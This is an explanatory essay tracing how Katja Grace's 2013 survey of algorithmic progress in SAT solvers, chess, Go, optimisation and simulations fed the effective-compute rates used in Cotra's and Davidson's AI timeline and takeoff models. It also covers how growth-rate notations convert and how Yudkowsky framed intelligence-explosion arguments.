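# How estimates of progress in classical algorithms entered the effective-compute assumptions of AI timeline and takeoff models

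## Effective compute and why forecasts need a rate of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new solver takes one hour on a problem that took its predecessor two hours on the same machine, the algorithm has improved by a factor of two. Computer scientists have tracked such gains for decades in classical algorithms, meaning methods outside modern deep learning for well-defined problems such as logic puzzles, optimisation, factoring and board games. More recently, researchers who forecast artificial intelligence from trends in computation have included a rate of algorithmic progress in their models, and the forecast dates depend heavily on that rate.

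*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of mostly classical algorithms, was one of the few early sources for a rate of algorithmic progress. Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. Forecasters continued to cite that finding in work about systems very unlike those Grace had studied.

### What effective compute measures

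A computation-based forecast begins with a guess about how much computation it would take to train a powerful AI system. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made such a guess in a report generally known as Bio Anchors. She based it on analogies with biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs.

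Any guess of this kind depends on the algorithms available when it is made. Cotra's requirement applies to the algorithms of 2020, and a developer in 2035 would presumably train a system with better ones. The requirement shrinks as algorithms improve, so a forecast needs to include a rate of algorithmic progress to avoid predicting too late a year.

A forecaster can account for algorithmic progress either by lowering the compute requirement each year or by holding it at its 2020 level and counting each later FLOP as more than one. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, treats the two methods as equivalent and uses the second. His *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute, where "software" means the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of a base year. In his illustration, one FLOP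 spent with 2025 software might be worth ten spent with 2020 software.

The base year for effective compute is a convention. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, two OpenAI researchers, had already used the term with 2012 as the base in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the computation of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and got a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. The calculation relies on a hypothetical estimate of the computation needed to enlarge the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas, until they matched the models of 2018. Hernandez and Brown flagged this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest.

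Davidson's unit has the base year in its name. A training run's size in 2020-FLOP is the number of FLOP that the same capabilities would have required with 2020 algorithms. Part 1 of his report, the *Takeoff speeds report*, splits it into three factors:

**2020-FLOP = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × 2020-FLOP per FLOP**

The first factor grows when developers spend more, the second when hardware gets cheaper, and the third when algorithms get better. For example, Davidson estimated that the largest publicly known training run of mid-2022, Google's language model PaLM, cost around $10 million and used around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If algorithms had become twice as efficient since 2020, the third factor would be 2, and the run would count as 6 × 10²⁴ 2020-FLOP.

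The third factor is much harder to observe than the other two. Developers can look up what they paid and what their chips can do, but measuring the third directly would require knowing how many FLOP it would take to train the system in question at two different dates. No such figures exist for a system that nobody has built. Davidson says that trustworthy estimates of this kind would be ideal, but he instead has data on the decline in the compute needed to reach fixed scores on particular benchmarks. Every rate in these models is therefore a proxy from some task that people have already solved. This reliance on proxies allowed evidence from logic solvers and chess programs into the discussion.

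Proxies also come in different units. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that published Grace's survey, described algorithmic progress in its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. Hernandez and Brown hold performance fixed and measure how much the required computation has fallen. The two descriptions are equivalent for a solver's running time, but not for a chess program's rating. The program may gain rating points on an unchanged machine, but converting those points into a reduction in computation requires knowing how many points a doubling of hardware would have added. Accuracy scores are similarly hard to convert. Hernandez and Brown point out that a rise from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is far more impressive than a rise from 89 to 94, although each is about five points.

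Using a single multiplier also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, which may not be true. In a 2026 newsletter reviewing the evidence, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, described experiments comparing a modern Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with an older type of network called an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When gains vary with scale like this, the amount of algorithmic progress depends on the size of the training run. Epoch also prefers the term "software progress" because some of the saving, perhaps most of it, comes from better training data rather than from algorithms in the strict sense.

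### Halving times, yearly factors and growth rates

Researchers in this field state the same rate in at least four notations, and converting between them can easily introduce large errors.

The halving time is how long it takes for the computation needed for a fixed result to fall by half. Efficiency doubles over the same interval, so a 16-month halving time and a 16-month doubling time describe the same trend. With a halving time of H months, efficiency grows each year by a factor of 2^(12/H), which is about 1.41 if H is 24 and 2 if H is 12. Over ten years, these rates compound to gains of 32-fold and 1,024-fold.

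The halving time is the length of the period divided by the number of doublings in efficiency during it. AlexNet, an image classifier, set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 researchers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times fewer FLOP. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings. Over seven years, that is one doubling every 15 months or slightly more, close to the 16 months they report.

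Most of the confusion comes from percentages. "Growth of 28 percent" ordinarily means that a quantity is 1.28 times as large after a year. Davidson's percentages are instantaneous rates, which compound continuously, so a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^g in a year, where e is about 2.718. His 28 percent is thus a factor of e^0.28, or about 1.32, and his 40 percent is a factor of 1.49. The two readings are nearly equal below about 10 percent, but the difference grows at higher rates. A threefold yearly gain is 200 percent in the ordinary notation and 110 percent in the instantaneous one.

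Instantaneous growth rates are worth the inconvenience because, unlike ordinary yearly percentages, they can be added when the quantities themselves are multiplied. The growth rate of 2020-FLOP is therefore the sum of the growth rates of spending, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency.

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Instantaneous rate | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.00 | 69% | 0.30 |
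| 13 months | 1.90 | 64% | 0.28 |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 52% | 0.23 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 35% | 0.15 |
| 30 months | 1.32 | 28% | 0.12 |
| 36 months | 1.26 | 23% | 0.10 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Confusing the columns makes little difference over one year but a large one over twenty. A reader who takes an instantaneous rate of 28 percent for an annual factor of 1.28 will expect a 139-fold gain over twenty years instead of about 270-fold.

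### Timeline models and takeoff models

A timeline model computes the year in which the largest training run first exceeds the requirement for the target system. Cotra's target was transformative AI, which would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Davidson's is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can. A takeoff model computes a duration, which for Davidson is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

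Both calculations divide a gap in effective compute by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* works through a simplified case in which AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms and some weaker system would take 10³⁰, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30 percent a year, FLOP per dollar at 40 percent and algorithmic efficiency at 40 percent, all instantaneous rates. Together they add up to 110 percent, or just under half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes about 13 years. With the other rates unchanged, it takes nearly 20 years if algorithms don't improve and a little over nine if they improve at 80 percent a year.

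In a timeline model like Cotra's, the forecaster chooses a halving time for the compute requirement, and the model applies it every year until algorithmic efficiency reaches an assumed ceiling. This algorithmic term is one of four main components, along with the 2020 compute requirement, the price of computation and the willingness to spend. On Davidson's reading of Cotra's best-guess figures, it supplies about a third of the early growth in effective compute, so an error in it directly affects the forecast date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that John Crox recalculated Davidson's later model with growth rates estimated by Epoch, which moved the predicted year of AGI from 2043 to 2030. Several terms changed at once, so algorithms don't account for the whole thirteen-year shift, but the retrospective identifies the algorithmic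 term as by far the worst estimate.

The takeoff model calculates the rate of algorithmic progress for each year from the amount of research that people and AI systems do. The forecaster instead supplies the returns to software research, usually written r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Better algorithms yield more effective compute, which can run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. If r is above 1 and AI systems do all the research, this feedback loop makes each doubling of efficiency arrive sooner than the last, even on a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, the doublings slow down unless the stock of chips grows.

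A takeoff model thus needs more historical data than a timeline model does. A halving time can be estimated from a record of results alone, but estimating r also requires a record of the effort behind those results, and such records are scarce. Grace noted in 2013 that inputs are generally harder to measure than outputs, and most of her data concerned outputs.

### From 2013 to 2023

The documents connecting Grace's survey to Davidson's model span ten years. In 2013 MIRI released *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's report on I. J. Good's thesis of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that can improve their own design become rapidly more capable. Grace's survey followed on 2 August, according to MIRI (2013), which had collected the data to shed light on the subject of Yudkowsky's report. In her introduction, Grace suggests that if algorithms reliably become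 twice as good in anything from six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

By 2017, AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence relevant to AI forecasts, had repeated the 2013 results on a summary page, *Trends in algorithmic progress*. The project warned readers that it had not updated the results, although progress in machine learning in particular seemed to have sped up since.

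Hernandez and Brown published their measurements of neural networks in May 2020. They quoted Grace's main conclusion in their review of earlier work and extended her data on one kind of optimisation problem. In her Bio Anchors report, also from 2020, Cotra drew on Hernandez and Brown for her algorithmic halving times and discussed Grace's survey alongside them. Davidson then built his takeoff model on Cotra's framework. He posted a draft titled *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* on 23 January 2023, and Open Philanthropy published the report on its own site on 27 June.

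A chain of citations therefore links solvers and chess programs to a simulation of the arrival of AGI, but the citations alone don't show how much the later parameters depend on the evidence from 2013, or what Cotra and Davidson would have assumed without it. The number changed form more than once. Grace's headline figure is a ratio between two kinds of progress, which gives a speed only when combined with a rate for hardware. Cotra needed a halving time, and Davidson needed a return on research effort. Each author also had other evidence and made adjustments by judgement. An author may cite a survey because a parameter depends on it, as a check on a figure from elsewhere, or because it was the only earlier work on the subject.

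## The 2013 survey and the claim that algorithms gained half as much as hardware, or as much

Later forecasters cite a finding that Grace's survey states in one sentence of its abstract. The survey supports it with about fifty pages of charts and commentary on solvers, games, simulations and early machine learning, which she drew from contests, rating lists, lecture slides and correspondence. The evidence varies widely in quality, and only some of it allows a comparison with hardware.

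### The gain ratio

Gains in computing multiply. Suppose a new machine runs a program 100 times faster and a new algorithm needs a tenth as many steps. The problem then takes a thousandth of the time. Dividing 100 by 10 makes hardware look ten times as important as the algorithm, although it supplied only two of the three factors of ten. Logarithms remove this distortion because they turn multiplication into addition. The gain ratio is therefore:

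**gain ratio = log(improvement due to algorithms) ÷ log(improvement due to hardware)**

Both improvements must cover the same period, but the logarithm can have any base. In the example, the ratio is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. The algorithms' share of the total gain is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, which here is a third.

Grace's wording is easy to misread. Her range of 50 to 100 percent is the ratio of algorithmic gains to hardware gains, not algorithms' share of total progress, which is between a third and a half. If algorithmic gains are half as large as hardware gains, they make up a third of the total. In chess, she attributes about half of all progress to hardware, which leaves about half for algorithms and makes the ratio about 1.

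When both trends are steady, the ratio equals hardware's doubling time divided by the algorithms' halving time. Few of Grace's sources give a figure for hardware. For the rest, the calculations below assume that hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. At that pace, it becomes about 1.6 times faster each year and 100 times faster in a decade. Grace did not calculate the resulting ratios, which are derived here from the published figures.

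### SAT solvers

A SAT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Grace used results from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which gave her 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems. The organisers ran every entrant on the same machines and kept those machines from 2007 to 2009, so any gain between those two contests came from the solvers.

Most problems appeared only once, so Grace's main comparison covers 189 cases in which an industrial or handcrafted problem returned in the next contest and at least one entrant solved it. For each, she divided the best time in the later contest by the best time two years earlier. The average ratio was 0.65, a reduction of about 19 percent a year. Times fell by 13 percent a year in the first interval and 36 percent a year in the second. By 2011 the organisers had switched to a newer processor with a slower clock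 and sixteen times the memory, but Grace doubted that the switch explained the difference. Randomly generated problems never recur exactly, so for those she compared the 25th and 75th percentiles of solving times for each type of problem. These fell by 12 and 29 percent a year.

Her summary gives a lower range of 5 to 15 percent a year, and her conclusions give about 10 percent. She does not reconcile these figures with her tables. The summary's range corresponds to a gain ratio of 0.1 to 0.3, and the tables correspond to a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7. A reader who relies on the tables will therefore credit SAT algorithms with at least twice as much progress as a reader who relies on the summary.

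The estimate also depends on which average is used. Grace found that the ratios of later to earlier solution times were spread almost evenly between zero and one, apart from a few problems that took much longer the second time. A perfectly even spread has an ordinary mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean, which suits gains that multiply, of about 0.37. Over two years, the first implies an annual reduction of 29 percent and the second 39 percent. Grace warned that her weighting understates progress because it gives too much weight to problems that someone happened to solve unusually fast in the first year. Harder problems improved faster, with those that initially took over 100 seconds improving by 24 percent a year and those that took under a second by 9 percent.

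Retrospective accounts make algorithmic progress look much faster. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, compiled a list of problems to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 180,000-fold. Hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would have contributed a factor of about 25. Even if the times include all seven years of hardware improvement, which Grace could not establish, algorithms contributed about 2.7 times as many doublings in speed as hardware did on this problem. No solver could solve another problem on the same list at any point in the period.

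Grace suggested that running historical algorithms on modern machines could give more reliable data. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this and also the reverse. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The old solvers on the new machine solved between 71 and 93 problems, and the new solvers on the old machine solved between 77 and 106. On these problems, two decades of better algorithms were therefore worth at least as much as two decades of better hardware, which suggests a ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains of about 1 or slightly more. Fichte and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other problem sets or to solvers they missed.

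The gap between this result and the ratio of 0.1 to 0.3 comes partly from the hardware assumption. In the experiment, the processor's clock speed rose from 467 megahertz to 2.6 gigahertz, less than sixfold. Doubling every 18 months over the same twenty years would give a factor of about 10,000, though clock speed isn't the only thing that makes a processor fast. Fichte and colleagues tested only solvers that run one step at a time, which can't use the extra cores on a modern chip. A hardware figure that counts those cores will make the solvers' progress look smaller by comparison.

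### Chess and Go

Game programs require an additional conversion because their progress is measured in rating points. Chess uses the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. With a gap of 100 points, the stronger player wins about 65 percent of the time. If every doubling of computing speed adds the same number of points, then Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of speed, and the gain ratio is the points due to algorithms divided by the points due to hardware.

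Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. One rating list showed that rate from 1985 to 2007, and a 1994 estimate put the rate since 1960 at roughly 40.

Grace's sources disagree on how many of those points came from faster machines. In experiments from the 1970s, a program called BELLE gained about 200 points for each additional level of moves it searched, and by another estimate, searching one more level requires a sixfold increase in speed. Together these imply 77 points per doubling of speed, so hardware alone would have added 52 points a year and left nothing for algorithms. Grace considered that implausible, and noted that the gain per level shrinks for programs rated above 2,000, a rating the best programs had reached by around 1980. Estimates from chess forums were 60 points per doubling, which leaves 10 points a year for algorithms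 and gives a ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains of 0.25.

A third estimate comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which in 2008 moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. Grace subtracted rough allowances for the cores and the operating system and attributed the remaining 0 to 30 points to the doubled processor speed. At 30 points per doubling the ratio is 1.5, and it rises without limit as the points per doubling approach zero.

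Grace's judgement that hardware accounted for about half of the progress implies around 38 points per doubling. That is a reasonable value near the middle of the evidence, though she describes the estimates as very noisy. A rating list that tests programs on equivalent hardware gives better evidence that algorithms contributed substantially. On that list, the top program of 2013 rated 256 points above the best of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. However, nearly all of the gain came in one jump in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka appeared.

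The difference in strength between two Go players can be measured by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. By this measure, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Experiments with two programs, MoGo and FatMan, found that doubling computation added roughly 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels of play. If computation doubled every 18 months, hardware would contribute about 67 points a year. For algorithms to have contributed as much as hardware, a stone would therefore have to be worth about 133 Elo points. Grace did not convert stones to Elo points, and wrote only that the scale of the hardware gains was consistent with about half of all progress.

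Another weakness of the Go records is that many come from an online server where programmers can use any computer they like, and they tend to bring more powerful ones to important tournaments. If their spending on computers rose while chips got faster, hardware accounted for more of the improvement than an 18-month doubling suggests. Earlier data come from a series of prize matches against young human players, for which Grace could not readily find the hardware or time limits. The record handicap in those matches fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three years.

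### Mixed integer programming and the linear programming case

Linear programming finds the best way to allocate quantities, such as a factory's output, when the objective and all the constraints are linear. Mixed integer programming (MIP) also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. Companies have paid for software to solve both kinds of problem for decades. Much of Grace's data on them comes from Robert Bixby, one of the developers of the commercial solver Gurobi. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby 2015) lists the first linear program ever solved, in 1947, which had nine constraints and 77 variables and took 120 man-days.

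For MIP, Bixby compared successive versions of CPLEX, another commercial solver, released between 1991 and 2007. As far as Grace could tell, he ran every version at one time on the same hardware, which makes the MIP evidence the cleanest in the survey in that respect. He used 1,852 real-world problems from a library of 2,791, after removing duplicates, many problems he considered too easy and a few he considered too hard. Speed roughly doubled every year, though some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. Since hardware speed doubled every 18 months, the gain ratio is 1.5.

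Hernandez and Brown extended these data to cover 21 years of CPLEX and Gurobi releases and found that solver speed doubled every 13 months, a ratio of about 1.4. They knew of no related domain with faster measured progress. They also pointed out that the tests cut off any search that ran too long. The weaker early solvers must have reached this limit more often, so the cut-off understated their running times more, and the true speedup was probably larger.

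The MIP ratio can be above or below 1, depending on the hardware figure used. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on these solvers, cites a 780,000-fold machine-independent speedup between 1991 and 2015 and a hardware speedup of about 570,000-fold between 1993 and 2015. Hardware thus doubled every 14 months, a little faster than the algorithms, and the ratio is about 0.9. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from 2001 and 2020 directly. On average, hardware had become about 20 times faster, while algorithms had improved about 50-fold for MIP, a ratio of 1.3, and ninefold for linear programming, a ratio of 0.7.

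If Koch and colleagues had assumed 18-month doublings instead, hardware would have gained a factor of about 6,500 and the MIP ratio would have dropped to 0.45. A 50-fold gain in 19 years is a doubling every 40 months, far slower than the earlier doubling every 12 or 13 months. The slowdown is probably smaller than it looks. Koch and colleagues stress that speedups vary enormously between problems and that their averages considerably understate algorithmic progress, because the old solvers could not finish many problems that new ones solve in seconds.

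Three years before Grace's survey, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published an often-quoted comparison for linear programming in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), in a sidebar on algorithms and Moore's law. Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin, had told the council about a benchmark production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about one minute, a 43 million-fold improvement. Grötschel credited faster processors with a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms with a factor of roughly 43,000.

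On a logarithmic scale, those numbers amount to 4.6 orders of magnitude from algorithms and 3 from hardware, so algorithms gained about 1.5 times as much as hardware and account for about 60 percent of the total. Dividing the raw factors instead gives a ratio of 43. The hardware figure matches the assumption used above, since a factor of 1,000 in 15 years is one doubling every 18 months. The council's sidebar also cites a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain for MIP between 1991 and 2008. It gives no hardware factor for that case, but if hardware doubled every 18 months, the logarithmic ratio would be 1.3.

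Grace cites a production-planning problem from one of Grötschel's talks, evidently the same one. The yearly rates in that talk, twofold until 1997 and 2.1-fold afterwards, compound to a speedup of about 44,000-fold. She adds that the example "was very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups." Her other source on linear programming, a chart from Bixby, shows a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms and a 1,600-fold gain from hardware, a ratio of 1.1 when the gains are compared on a log scale. The chart shows little algorithmic progress after 2004, so an average that included later years would be lower.

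### Simulations, factoring and machine learning

The evidence on physics simulations comes from a 2004 report by David Keyes and colleagues that argued for funding large-scale simulation in the United States. Grace read its chart of effective computing speed in magnetic fusion simulations as showing about equal contributions from hardware and from everything else, a ratio of about 1. For simulations of spin systems, which are simple models of magnets, Keyes and colleagues wrote that faster computers brought three orders of magnitude of improvement between 1970 and 1995 and better algorithms brought seven. That is a ratio of 2.3, the highest in the survey for a whole class of problems. But three orders of magnitude is a modest estimate for 25 years of hardware progress. Doubling every 18 months would bring five, which would lower the ratio to 1.4.

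Progress in factoring, or finding the prime numbers whose product is a given large number, is well documented, but the records don't separate gains from algorithms from gains from hardware. Grace reported that the largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. The processor time spent on record attempts also grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. Researchers can factor a larger number by using more computers for longer, so each new record combines better methods, cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

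AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017) revised the 2013 survey's factoring data but did not separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains. The largest number factored by then had 232 digits, and factoring it in 2009 had taken the equivalent of almost 2,000 years on a single processor core. The record had grown by an average of 4.5 digits a year since 1970, and by about 6 a year between 1988 and 2009. AI Impacts noted that isolating the contribution of algorithms would require working out how much computation each additional digit normally takes.

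Grace's machine learning data don't yield a ratio either, because they are mostly accuracies and error rates, which don't convert readily into savings of computation. Reported accuracy in parsing, the task of finding the grammatical structure of a sentence, rose from 90 percent in 1992 to 93.2 percent in 2008, though the tests are not strictly comparable. The amount of training data was also changing. Two studies of speech transcription found that errors fell by a constant amount each time the data grew by a constant factor, an effect separate from those of better algorithms and faster processors.

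The most important result in this part of the survey had causes that are hard to separate. In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun described how Geoffrey Hinton's team had won an image-recognition contest the previous October with about 15 percent error, against 25 percent for everyone else. LeCun said the method was already established and credited its success to a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, which let the team train on a large dataset in about a week on a single machine. Whether such an advance counts as hardware, software or data depends on definitions that Grace's survey did not need to settle. The gain ratio therefore includes nothing from the domain closest to the AI systems that forecasters care about, and researchers measured hardware and algorithmic progress there only later.

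### How the range compares with the evidence

| Evidence | Period | Hardware figure | Gain ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT competitions, rate in the summary | 2007–2011 | 18-month doubling | 0.1–0.3 |
| SAT competitions, rates in the tables | 2007–2011 | 18-month doubling | 0.3–0.7 |
| Chess | about four decades | Elo points per doubling, disputed | about 1; from 0 to above 1.5 |
| Go | about three decades | Elo points per doubling | about 1 |
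| Fusion simulations | unclear | from the source | about 1 |
| Spin-system simulations | 1970–1995 | from the source | 2.3 |
| MIP | 1991–2007 | 18-month doubling | 1.5 |
| Linear programming, Bixby's chart | before 2004 | from the source | 1.1 |
| Linear programming, Grötschel's model | 1988–2003 | from the source | 1.5 |
| Factoring | 1970s–2009 | no split possible | none |
| Machine learning | various | no split possible | none |

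Neither the summary nor the conclusions of Grace's report contains a calculation that yields her range of 50 to 100 percent. Chess, Go and the fusion simulations support the upper end, and her conclusions say that the games point to roughly equal contributions from algorithms and hardware. No domain in her summary matches the lower end. SAT falls below it, and every other domain with a known split has a ratio of 1 or more. She may have started from the domains near 1 and reduced the figure because of SAT and her doubts about the other data. That would be sensible, but it would make the range a judgement. The range is also narrower than the evidence, which runs from 0.1 to 2.3. The economist Robin Hanson found the near-equality at its upper end puzzling.

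Grace called the survey "a collection of first glances" and said that she would neither analyse the data extensively nor try to draw out all the implications. She worried most about selection, because people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly, and some of them, like Keyes and colleagues, do so to win support for a field. She advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, and to prefer competitions to retrospective accounts and problems that someone singled out before the progress occurred.

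By those standards the SAT competitions deserve the most weight, and they give the lowest ratios in the table. The highest come from spin systems, MIP and Grötschel's model, which all attracted attention because they had improved so much. Selecting domains for their progress would produce this pattern, although a handful of domains can't establish that it did. The test by Fichte and colleagues suggests that SAT's low ratio is partly due to the short period and the hardware assumption. Grace also thought an optimistic sample was useful because it can indicate the upper end of what algorithms achieve.

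Grace also expected easily tracked metrics, such as speed on a fixed set of problems, to overstate progress in the qualities that people want, because researchers work to improve what they can track. Speech recognition, for instance, may improve much faster on a standard test than across the range of situations in which people would like to use it. She noted that developers sometimes give up speed to make their programs more general, easier to maintain and more usable, but she did not know how this affects the rate of improvement.

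Others have since questioned how well any such sample represents algorithms in general. A commenter on MIRI's announcement of Grace's report thought its domains were largely those with the most easily available data. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, criticised the president's council for resting a claim about "many areas" on linear solvers alone, and tried to avoid this problem by sampling 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enormously. The median family gained 6 percent a year on inputs of a thousand items, 15 percent on a million and 28 percent on a billion. If hardware doubles every 18 months, the ratios of algorithmic to hardware progress are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. But Sherry and Thompson counted only reductions in the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case.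 *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the speed of modern MIP solvers to decades of small refinements in branching, preprocessing and search. A worst-case measure can miss most of these. Although the textbook sample is broader than Grace's, it probably understates progress in the kind of solver she studied.

Later readers saw her range with few of these details. When AI Impacts restated it in 2017, it kept the figures of fifty to one hundred percent but added "with low confidence".

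## What writers on an intelligence explosion took from the ratio

MIRI collected Grace's data to inform a debate about machines that improve their own design. The debaters wanted to know how much further improvement such a machine would get from each gain in its abilities. That requires a rate of return on research, which the ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains doesn't measure. But the ratio did raise the question of whether the two kinds of progress are independent, which matters for every later forecast.

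### The return on reinvested intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what return a self-improving machine would get from investing its intelligence in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms for thinking. He also asked, in his online announcement of the paper, *New report*, whether this reinvestment would die out or grow explosively.

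Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a nuclear reactor. Its behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1 it grows exponentially. He applied the same idea to AI and described three outcomes. With k below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress peters out. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. With k far above 1 and little delay between rounds, a single system could quickly outgrow everyone else.

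The delay matters as much as k does. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thought new chips would cause a similar delay in AI because someone has to build factories for them, whereas a system can use a better algorithm immediately. He pointed out that an investment returning 100-fold in a year is far worse than one returning 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second would grow about 6,300-fold over the year. Partly for this reason, he expected gains from algorithms to dominate an intelligence explosion and avoided relying on Moore's law.

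### Yudkowsky's evidence on algorithms

Yudkowsky came closest to stating a gain ratio when he wrote that, in any field of computing with visible progress, it is usually better to run modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. That holds only if algorithms have improved by a larger factor than hardware, so he was in effect claiming a gain ratio above 1. Grace later gave algorithms less credit than Yudkowsky had, since the range in her survey has an upper limit of 1. When Fichte and colleagues made a similar comparison with SAT solvers, over two decades instead of one, the two combinations performed about equally well, with a small advantage for the new algorithms.

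Yudkowsky cited no source for the general claim, but he was sure that it held for chess. He gave Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov, a rating of around 2,700 Elo points on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, scored 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about 500 points more with a fifth of the arithmetic. If doubling the speed adds 60 points, as the chess forums in Grace's survey estimated, the software improvement was worth more than ten doublings of speed. But the comparison probably overstates the software improvement, because Deep Blue also used specialized chess chips, whose work isn't included in the floating-point count.

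He similarly thought that in AI, hardware improvements usually contribute less than software improvements. None of these passages includes a halving time or a gain ratio, and their only figures for algorithmic gains are the chess scores.

Yudkowsky's paper influenced Grace's survey. His paper was the first in MIRI's numbered series of technical reports for 2013 and hers was the third, and she cites him in her opening paragraph. He revised his paper as late as 13 September, six weeks after her survey came out, but its passages on algorithms still don't use her results. In the sentence where she cites him, Grace also cites *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 overview by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that Yudkowsky also recommends. She cites both works for the premise that software minds could improve as quickly as their algorithms, not for a measured rate of improvement.

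The evidence Grace was able to collect for the survey consists mainly of records of progress over time. Yudkowsky thought that such a record for chess programs was a poor guide to the future, because the pace depended on the people doing the work. He proposed modelling chess progress as a function of computing resources and the total time engineers had spent on the algorithms, so that a forecaster could work out what would happen with different engineers.

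He also doubted that hardware and algorithms contribute separately, because he thought each makes improvements in the other more valuable. He compared this to a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1 percent, which would be a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. On a weak enough computer, the first version of an algorithm may perform so badly that nobody has a reason to improve it.

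He concluded from this that it was pointless to predict the arrival of AI by plotting Moore's law, since "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed." Cotra's timeline model answers part of this objection, because its compute requirement falls as algorithms improve. But the forecaster chooses the rate of decline in advance, and that rate stays the same if hardware progress speeds up or slows down.

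### Grace's inference about the length of an explosion

Grace bases her suggestion that an intelligence explosion might take half a year to five years on how long algorithms take to become twice as good, not on the gain ratio. The ratio is consistent with her estimate if hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, because her range of 50 to 100 percent then implies that algorithms double in efficiency every 18 to 36 months. SAT solving, one of her domains, doesn't fit, because solvers that take 10 percent less time each year need more than six and a half years to double in speed.

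She did not show how she got from a doubling time to the length of an explosion. Yudkowsky described a related calculation for hardware, which he called "fully naive". In it, human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, then become programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third four and a half, and so on. The intervals add up to 36 months, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

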